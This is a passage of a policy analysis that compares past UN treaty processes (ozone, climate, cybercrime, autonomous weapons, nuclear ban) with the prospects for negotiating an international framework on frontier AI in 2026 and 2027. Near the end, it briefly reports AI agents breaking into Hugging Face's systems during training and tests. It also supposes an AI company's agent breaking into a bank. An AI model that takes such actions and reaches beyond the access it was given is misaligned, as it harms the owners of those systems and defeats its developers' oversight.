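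Raising the threshold to above 85 per cent, but no higher than 90, would fix this. The treaty would then need both the United States and China, and other countries could not block it through their share of computing power. Each of the two would have a veto, as each permanent member of the Security Council does.

Computing power is also a less stable measure than CFC consumption. Montreal's negotiators based each country's weight on 1986 figures, so no country could change its weight by building factories during the talks. An AI treaty would need a similar base year, but the figures could be badly out of date by the time enough governments had ratified it.

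### Climate: from the 1988 panel to the 1992 convention

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala, 1998) describes how American officials pressed for a panel in which governments took part, after an advisory group of independent scientists had begun to call for action. Governments therefore helped shape the IPCC's conclusions from the start.

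On 6 December 1988, the General Assembly endorsed the new IPCC in resolution 43/53 and asked it to review, among other things, possible elements of a future climate convention. The AI Panel has no such task. The IPCC is now known for its rule that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but its first mandate was much closer to treaty-making.

The IPCC completed its first report in August 1990. Its scientists were certain that human emissions were raising atmospheric greenhouse gas concentrations, but they did not expect to detect the resulting warming unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments started treaty talks anyway, which suggests that the AI Panel's "evidence dilemma" need not prevent negotiations.

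On 21 December 1990 the General Assembly adopted resolution 45/212, which created a negotiating committee open to all UN members. The committee was to finish a convention in time for the Rio de Janeiro summit in June 1992. Many developing countries preferred talks under the Assembly to talks under the IPCC, where rich countries had more scientists and more influence. The committee first met in February 1991 and adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992, less than 17 months after the resolution. The convention took effect on 21 March 1994.

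| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific body created | 1977 | 1988 |
| Governments open treaty talks | 1981 | 1990 |
| Framework convention adopted | 1985 | 1992 |
| First protocol with binding limits adopted | 1987 | 1997 |
| That protocol takes effect | 1989 | 2005 |

Governments agreed on the climate convention quickly by leaving out binding targets, which the United States refused. The convention only asked industrialised countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. Governments added binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which also had a weighted rule for taking effect: the industrialised countries that ratified had to account for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, stayed out. Russia, with about 17 per cent, could then block the protocol by itself, and the protocol took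 effect in 2005 only after Russia had ratified.

### Government approval, line by line

IPCC scientists write long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments comment on drafts of both, but at the final meeting they negotiate only the summary. Delegates see each sentence on a screen and propose changes until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole.

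The main drawback is that any government can delay or weaken a sentence it dislikes. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought a finding on human influence on the climate, and delegates argued at length before settling on the word "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts showing emissions by country income group from a summary, partly because they feared others would use the groups in treaty talks. The report's chapters still contained the material, but far fewer officials read them than the summary.

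In return, a government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dismiss the findings later. Negotiators can begin with sentences that every delegation has accepted, and officials learn the evidence while they argue over it. This protection is limited. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

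Governments do not approve the AI Panel's reports, so its members could publish a first report and a brief on AI agents within eight months of their appointment. The IPCC's most recent full round of reports took about eight years. The United States or China could have weakened the Panel's warnings about losing control of AI agents if governments had to approve the text line by line, but as it stands, either government can say that it never accepted those warnings.

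### How the AI Panel differs

| | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the findings | Officials from research countries sat on the committee | Approve summaries line by line | Appointed the members but do not approve reports |
| Mandate for treaty talks | From 1981 | From 1990 | None by early December 2026 |
| Measuring the hazard | Ozone levels and tonnes of chemicals | Temperature, gas concentrations and emissions | Disputed tests, and data that companies mostly control |
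| Substitutes for the product | Expected within years | Limited and costly in 1992 | Only for some uses |
| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Months |

The missing mandate is the easiest of these differences to remove, because the General Assembly could adopt one by a vote. The Assembly would not need better science first, since governments opened both the ozone and the climate talks while the evidence was still uncertain.

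Frontier AI is harder to measure than ozone or CFCs. Any well-equipped laboratory can measure ozone, and customs officers can count tonnes of CFCs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that leading frontier AI developers had begun to restrict models that crossed certain risk thresholds, but that they set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. A treaty could limit computing power, which is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

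AI also has no close equivalent of the chemicals that replaced CFCs. The best candidate is task-specific AI. The Panel found that such systems bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined and the data exist, and gave the example of AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A hospital could use a specialised system to read scans without a frontier model. But companies have invested in general-purpose systems because these can do many jobs, including jobs nobody has planned for. A frontier AI company that switched to task-specific systems would have to give up much of what it sells, whereas DuPont could hope to sell its customers a replacement chemical for the same refrigerator.

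AI does resemble the ozone case in having few producers. The Panel identified several steps in the supply chain where a single company holds at least 80 per cent of the world market, including chip design (Nvidia), the making of the most advanced chips (TSMC) and the machines that print them (ASML). Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and restrict chip sales to countries outside a treaty. But the few governments that control these steps already use export controls for their own purposes, so China would be unlikely to see such a rule as neutral regulation.

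The largest difference between ozone and AI may be the pace of change. The Montreal Protocol gave companies about twelve years to halve their use of CFCs. Over the same period, frontier AI would probably change so much that a limit written for today's models might be irrelevant or far too loose. The protocol offers a partial solution, because its members must review the limits regularly and can tighten them without negotiating a new treaty. Members of an AI agreement would have to do this much faster.

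### The debate over an "IPCC for AI"

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a commission on frontier AI and compared it with the IPCC. They hoped it could build expert agreement on risks and give governments a common basis for action. Countries without frontier companies have the most to gain from this, since few of them can test models themselves.

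The same researchers saw serious obstacles. The IPCC reviews a large body of published climate research, while research on the risks of advanced AI is relatively thin and the technology changes quickly. Political disputes could also damage a commission's credibility. The AI Panel has already faced versions of all these problems, including an American vote against its members.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis, Bateman and colleagues (2024) favoured having the UN produce broad assessments with wide participation, while independent scientists reported separately on the risks of advanced AI. The Panel and the International AI Safety Report now divide the work in roughly this way. The division protects the specialised report from UN politics, but governments have not accepted either set of findings as their own.

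A more basic objection is that governments may lack the will to act more than they lack evidence. The climate record supports this. By the time the Kyoto Protocol took effect, the IPCC had published three full assessments, and the largest industrialised emitter was still outside the treaty. The ozone record is more encouraging, but evidence was only one factor there, along with the threat of American regulation, a favourable estimate of costs and the prospect of substitutes. If American officials came to expect strict domestic rules on frontier AI, that might change their interest in a treaty more than another UN report would.

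The Würzburg meeting is probably a better model for the Panel than a full IPCC assessment. In two days, a few specialists compared specific treaty options using the same assumptions, which removed one excuse for delay. The Panel cannot run its own tests, but it could compare different research teams' findings on proposed limits on frontier AI without breaking the rule that bars it from making recommendations. However, the modellers at Würzburg already had a draft protocol to work from.

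## Consensus or majority vote: cybercrime, autonomous weapons and the nuclear ban

The main producing countries took part in the ozone and climate talks, but talks on an AI treaty might have to start against the wishes of the United States, which voted against appointing the Panel in February 2026. Governments would then have to decide whether a majority could overrule it. They have chosen different rules in other UN talks. They require consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons, but allowed a two-thirds vote in those on nuclear weapons. In the cybercrime talks, they aimed for consensus but allowed a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach it.

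### Cybercrime: a divided vote and an agreed text

Before the UN talks, the main treaty on cybercrime was the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe drew up and which countries elsewhere can join. Russia never signed it and objected, among other things, to an article that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if somebody with legal authority over the data agrees.

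Russia wanted a UN treaty instead, and on 27 December 2019 the General Assembly voted to open talks by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. China supported the resolution. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against it, arguing that the Budapest Convention was enough and that a new treaty could give governments an excuse to censor the internet. Excluding abstentions, 57 per cent of the votes were in favour, so the resolution would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 93 votes.

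The resolution created a negotiating committee open to all member states. The pandemic delayed the committee's first organisational meeting until May 2021, the same month the Assembly set its voting rule. Delegates had to try for consensus, but if that failed, two-thirds of those present and voting could decide matters of substance. The first negotiating session opened in New York on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Five more followed in Vienna and New York up to September 2023. The session meant to be the last ended in February 2024 without a deal, and delegates met for another two weeks that summer.

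In those last two weeks Iran forced votes on several human rights safeguards. Its proposal to delete a clause against using the treaty to suppress rights such as freedom of expression failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee then approved the whole text by consensus on 8 August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December, almost exactly five years after the divided vote that had started the talks.

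The treaty is much narrower than Russia wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Moscow also asked for offences of "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a treaty that covers hacking and fraud. Russia proposed the treaty but now plans to ratify it with reservations. RTB News' *UN Cybercrime Treaty to be Signed in Hanoi to Tackle Global Offences* (2025) notes that campaigners and technology companies fear it could lead to human rights abuses. One reason is that governments can use the treaty to request electronic evidence on any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and some countries punish political speech that severely.

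### Why the opponents stayed

The 60 states that had opposed the talks could not stop them, but the voting rule gave them a good reason to take part. Suppose all 172 states that took a position in 2019 had attended and voted. A two-thirds majority would have required 115 votes, so if the 60 opponents had held together, the other 112 states could not have reached it. If the opponents had walked out, 75 of the remaining 112 states could have adopted any text they wanted. The real margins were looser because attendance and alliances changed from one issue to the next, but the opponents clearly had more influence over the text by taking part than they would have had by staying away.

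A bad treaty could also hurt Western governments that never joined it, because American companies hold much of the data that foreign police ask for and do business in many of the countries that wanted the convention. Taking part in the talks did not commit any government to signing. Western delegates could also find allies among developing countries, many of which cared more about training and faster access to evidence than about Russia's list of speech offences.

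The United States let the UN cybercrime convention pass in 2024 but has not signed it. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories as of 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members. Several states that once opposed the talks have therefore accepted the result, at least formally. But the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and has three, more than a year after the signing ceremony in Hanoi.

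Some of the old disputes have also returned. In January 2026 delegates failed to agree on rules of procedure for meetings of the convention's future members. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) traces the disagreement mainly to two rules on the role of campaigners and other outsiders. Another meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp regards as a new opportunity for Russia to pursue its agenda of controlling information. States that disliked parts of the 2024 text could let it pass partly because they expected another chance to change it.

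### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of consensus

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

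Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up autonomous weapons in November 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the first mandate only asked the chair to convene an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions". After three such meetings from 2014 to 2016, the members set up a formal expert group, which has met since 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The CCW's 2021 review conference could not agree to start treaty talks.

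In 2023 the members gave the group a more specific task. According to a United Nations (2025) document, the group had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" but leave open what kind of instrument that would be. Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while the others could say they had promised nothing.

The group finished on time. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that members had adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country oversaw the talks, announced that 128 states had agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*). But 128 is the total number of CCW members, not the number that supported the text. Campaigners had already accused leading countries of stalling.

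Support for negotiations was nevertheless broad by then. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its members. Under simple majority voting, those 66 could have opened the talks by themselves.

### One week in Geneva

The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. On the first morning, Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), says that delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

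At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the closed meetings.

| Stage | Task proposed for 2027–2028 |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with every operative part in square brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
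| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on corridor conversations with delegates, but Rauf's account of the last changes agrees with his. Russia reportedly would not accept the word "negotiate", and its delegates were said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered the weapons. To win over both countries,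 supporters of a treaty gradually gave up the binding form, the prohibitions and the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia could accept the resulting agreement because it required nothing of them.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The new mandate supports that description, since it allows the expert group to write an instrument, whereas the earlier one covered only elements of an instrument. But governments will decide whether the text should be binding only after it is drafted, and any member can block that decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

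### A majority that has not used its votes

Governments have also voted on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Resolutions on these weapons go to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
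| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour of a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These majorities are huge, but they are little evidence of support for a treaty without the military powers. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), so states were voting to encourage a forum where any opponent could still say no. Some important governments did not support even that. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024, and Russia among the three that voted against. The United States was in neither group that year, but by November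 2026 it was resisting a mandate in Geneva.

Fewer governments want binding rules than vote for the yearly resolutions. During the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, about 60 per cent of the number that backed the latest resolution. An Assembly decision to open talks might need a two-thirds majority because it concerns peace and security, and 98 votes would then be enough only if no more than 49 states voted against. That is achievable, since many governments would abstain, but far less certain than one might expect from the votes on the yearly resolutions.

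António Guterres has pressed for such talks throughout. In October 2023 he and the ICRC's president jointly called for new rules by 2026 (Atlas of Wars). They renewed the appeal in August 2026, with a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). He sent the Geneva conference a video message asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase that delegates deleted a few days later. On 24 November, in the Security Council, he again asked governments to launch negotiations urgently (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His appeals gave campaigners a date to organise around, but he could not penalise Russia or the United States for missing it.

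Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did. In 2007, after the CCW had failed to open talks on that ban, Norway started the Oslo Process, a series of conferences outside the UN. The participants finished a treaty in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Rauf thinks a similar move on autonomous weapons depends on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether the treaty's supporters are willing to change forum. The Panel and the Dialogue cannot take over the subject because the Assembly excluded military AI from their work.

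### The nuclear ban: a text in six and a half months

On 23 December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and China abstained. The conference opened in New York on 27 March 2017 under rules that allowed decisions by two-thirds of those voting. It met for one week in March and a little over three weeks in June and July. Its president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, issued a first draft between the two sessions, and on 7 July the delegates adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention.

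The nuclear ban's negotiators worked quickly partly because none of the nine states with nuclear weapons attended, and neither did most of their allies. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, cast the only vote against the treaty. The other delegates already agreed that nobody should have nuclear weapons. They could also leave the most difficult technical question, how to verify that a state has dismantled its arsenal, to a future authority that they did not have to design.

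The nuclear ban treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. It bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to a campaign statement in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), 101 states had signed or joined by late 2026, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

### Did the ban change anything?

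Supporters argue that the ban works by making nuclear weapons less acceptable, as earlier treaties did for landmines and chemical weapons. Some banks and pension funds now cite it when they refuse to invest in companies that make the weapons. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and five months later the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared such threats "inadmissible".

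The timing fits, but Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, so the G20 had a strong reason to say this even without the treaty. The supporters' case is weaker on the weapons themselves. China has more than doubled its stockpile since 2017, other nuclear powers are modernising theirs, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. When the ban's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, Guterres warned that nuclear risks were rising, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

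The treaty still has some effect. At the review conference, its members agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing, although they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Victims had waited decades for the nuclear powers to offer something comparable. States that join also accept a legal duty not to host nuclear weapons or help others with them, which goes beyond what most had promised before.

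Nine years is a short trial, since a change in norms could take a generation to affect arsenals. But it is unclear what supporters would accept as evidence of failure, and there is very little evidence so far that the treaty has restrained a nuclear power. The sceptics have the stronger case about the states that possess the weapons, but they are wrong about the treaty's members, whose obligations and plans for helping victims are real.

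### The three processes side by side

| | Cybercrime convention | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Assembly vote of 79–60–33, December 2019 | CCW decision by consensus to hold discussions, November 2013 | Assembly vote of 113–35–13, December 2016 |
| Months from mandate to text | 60 | No treaty text after 156 months of talks | 6.5 |
| Decision rule | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Consensus | Two-thirds |
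| States with the capability | The United States, Russia and China all negotiated | The United States, Russia and China all take part | None of the nine nuclear states took part |
| Present effect | Not in force: 96 signatories, 3 of the 40 ratifications needed | No binding rules, and two more years of drafting | In force since 2021, but binds no nuclear state |

The month counts are not directly comparable. The cybercrime talks lost more than two years before their first negotiating session, largely because of the pandemic, and the CCW's members have never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Subject matter also explains some of the difference, since a ban on a weapon is easier to write than rules on how police forces share evidence. But the voting rule still explains a good deal of it. Because the CCW works by consensus, a minority in Geneva could prevent negotiations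 that most members wanted. The nuclear ban talks in New York could proceed by majority vote, so a similar minority could boycott them but not stop them.

### What this means for an AI treaty

Supporters of an AI treaty could probably open talks by a vote. The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, and even if dozens of those states hesitated over a binding treaty, Russia's 2019 proposal to open cybercrime treaty talks passed with only 79 votes. Supporters would then have to choose between a text that the leading AI states accept but may weaken and a stronger one that those states do not join.

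If the talks required consensus, the United States and China would have a reason to attend and little reason to fear the outcome. The talks might produce common definitions, a format for reporting incidents or a promise to protect children. Rules that let outsiders test a model before its release would be much harder to keep in the text, because they would burden a few companies whose governments could each block them. The night in Geneva shows how negotiators can weaken a text in this way. Each concession looked reasonable if it might win Russia's support, and nobody had decided beforehand at what point the text would be too weak to be worth having.

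A majority could write stricter rules, but the result might resemble the nuclear ban, with countries that have no frontier AI companies promising not to build systems they were not building anyway. Members of an AI treaty could have more leverage, however, because almost every country buys AI services, whereas the nuclear ban's members do not buy warheads. A large group of states could bar companies from selling models that had not passed an agreed test. A developer that wanted those customers would then have to take the test even if its own government stayed out. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules put similar pressure on countries outside it.

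This would give the majority some power over sales but very little over what happens before a model is sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during training and tests, before any customer could have refused to buy them. People can also copy a model with downloadable weights across a border without the developer's help. A government that objected could threaten tariffs or cut off access to chips, and smaller countries would find that pressure hard to withstand.

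The cybercrime talks offer a compromise in which governments open negotiations by majority vote, seek consensus, and vote on the outcome only if they can't reach it. But the reasons that kept Western states in those talks might not apply to the United States on AI. In 2019, 59 other states sided with it, enough to threaten to block a two-thirds majority. In February 2026, only Paraguay joined it in voting against the Panel. A delegation that expects to lose every vote has less reason to stay, and in 2012 the United States refused to sign ITU's treaty in Dubai after losing there. China would be in a stronger position because it often works with the G-77, whose members make up well over a third of the UN. A two-thirds rule could therefore protect China but not the United States.

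Delegates could deal with this by requiring the consent of the states with the largest computing capacity for any article that limits training, and letting a two-thirds majority decide everything else, including conditions for selling AI across borders and help for developing countries. Smaller states would dislike giving two governments a formal veto, although both already have one in practice over limits to training.

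## The Secretary-General's call for an AI framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the end of his term, António Guterres asked governments to agree on a common framework for managing the risks of AI. He was in Bridgetown, Barbados, for an AI safety summit that the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. Tan (2026) reports more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society in the Chinese news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

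### What Guterres asked for

Press reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, reports that he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework with "independent and credible oversight". *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN news service's account on allAfrica, reports that he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. The first version calls for a finished text by November 2027, while a single meeting would satisfy the second.

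Under the framework described in the UN account, states would agree on safety measures, standards and ways of testing AI, and set minimum rules on transparency. They would have independent bodies evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and they would help countries that cannot put all this into practice alone. The next day, in the Security Council, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. According to Xinhua, he added that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines.

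Guterres did not ask for a general AI treaty, though the word "framework" can suggest one because the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a treaty. Three days before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he said countries could use the framework to build their own national systems for AI safety. In the Council, Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument only on autonomous weapons.

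The hardest part of the proposal is independent oversight. An overseer needs access to models and company records, and a non-binding text cannot compel companies to provide it. The Advisory Body concluded in 2024 that states would have to accept treaty obligations before any institution could verify or enforce them. Without a treaty, oversight would have to rest on national law or the companies' consent. National law could work well in the United States, China or the European Union, where developers are based or have many customers, but a small country has much less leverage over them.

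A non-binding UN framework can still change national law over time. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed guiding principles on business and human rights, and several governments later turned parts of them into legal duties for companies. But the same history gives supporters of an AI treaty reason to worry. In 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start talks on a binding treaty on the same subject, and governments had still not finished it more than ten years later. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise argue that a framework makes one unnecessary.

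### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, does not bind any government, because the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. That is close to what the G-77 had asked for in Geneva, although the document's title refers to safety.

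Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, listed other proposals from the participants. They wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and stronger institutions to respond to AI risks. They also suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropists pay for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so that every country has a basic level of computing power.

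Gill argued that capacity is a safety matter, saying that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may not notice an attack by an AI agent, let alone report it. Training and equipment would therefore have to come before any global system of incident reporting could work, but they would not restrain the developer whose agent caused the incident.

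Mottley wanted small states to have some protection of their own. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay for the damage if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both and said the switch should be a condition of sale. A government can put such a condition in its own contracts without a treaty, but the company can decline to sell. The company would find it harder to refuse a group of buyers. Another limit is that the switch would protect only against models that Barbadians had bought.

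### How governments and companies responded

The United States was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Its position was already clear from a Security Council meeting on 23 September, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier could not be a reason to pause. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) summarises his speech and several others. Also in September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. The American government thus accepts safety promises by companies, but has given no sign that it wants governments to supervise them jointly.

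China's response was warmer and less specific. On 24 November its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged states to support the UN as the main channel for global technology governance, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese version, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), reports that he called for governance frameworks and standards with "broad consensus" and for AI to remain under human control. Neither version mentions him endorsing the one-year deadline or independent oversight. He also objected to "technological barriers", probably meaning American export controls on chips, so China may want relief from those controls in return for accepting limits.

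Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Two months later, Russia used the consensus requirement in Geneva to block negotiations on autonomous weapons. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the September meeting, wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for AI governance. Britain's foreign secretary said that people would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation.

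Some developers have asked for more than their own government will accept. *Tech leaders to UN* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same meeting that badly managed AI could endanger humanity, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future. AFP reports that both men, and Elon Musk, called in September for AI development to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to go ahead at full speed. Amodei and Altman give up little by speaking out unless governments act, and rules could also hamper their competitors. But their speeches make it harder for American officials to dismiss the danger as a belief held only by foreign regulators.

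### The calendar after Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He told AFP that he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a candidate, so the successor's views on AI are not yet known.

The Security Council recommends a Secretary-General and the General Assembly appoints one. A recommendation needs nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the poll of 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, with one permanent member against, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The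 UN has not announced what happens if the post is vacant on 1 January. Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker.

A caretaker Secretary-General could keep the UN's AI office running but would have little standing to press the United States or China. The selection process may also favour cautious candidates, since both governments can veto anyone whose AI plans they dislike. However, Guterres was selected twice through the same process before becoming a persistent critic of their AI race.

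The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations, the Assembly's president appointed the Dialogue's co-chairs, ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, on 16 October 2026. They have a little over six months to consult governments on the common understandings. Williams comes from a small G-77 country and Cha from an American ally with a large chip industry, so together they should be able to get most governments to listen.

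Governments will review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, with the common understandings as one of their starting points. Guterres's deadline falls about two months into that session.

### The earliest realistic path to a mandate

Neither Guterres nor his successor can open treaty negotiations. The next Secretary-General could propose adding the framework to the General Assembly's agenda, but governments would have to make every decision after that.

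| Decision | Who takes it | Earliest realistic date | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include frontier AI in the common understandings | Governments, in talks led by the co-chairs | May 2027 | Any persistent objector, if the co-chairs insist on consensus |
| Draft and sponsor a mandate | One or more member states | Summer 2027 | Nobody, although sponsors may give up if large blocs are hostile |
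| Take up the draft in the Compact's review or as a new item | General Assembly | September 2027 | A majority of those voting |
| Adopt the mandate | General Assembly | December 2027 | Half of those voting, or just over a third if the two-thirds rule applies |
| Pay for the talks | General Assembly, after advice from its budget committee | December 2027 | Just over a third of those voting, or large contributors that withhold money |
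| Choose a chair and a voting rule | The negotiating committee, unless the mandate settles it | Early 2028 | States that refuse to start without a consensus rule |

These dates depend on governments working about as fast as they did on the Panel and the Dialogue, which took seven months from the first consultation to the adoption of resolution 79/325. At that pace, if sponsors began consulting in May 2027, they would finish in December. Legally they could move sooner, because the Assembly can add an urgent item at any time by majority vote and does not have to wait for common understandings. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face, with serious damage, might persuade them to do so. Without one, December is optimistic, because a mandate for binding rules would be more contentious than an expert panel.

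The path is most likely to end at the second step. In September, the leaders of Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The first co-signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the call. These states are the obvious sponsors of a mandate, but agreeing to "explore creating" an institution falls well short of deciding to negotiate one.

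Even 32 sponsors would need support from the G-77, whose members are a majority in the Assembly. The group held out for stronger clauses on capacity-building in the talks on the Panel, and it could do the same here. The sponsors would probably have to offer a fund, technology or computing power along with the safety rules. China works closely with the group and could persuade it to support the framework or to wait.

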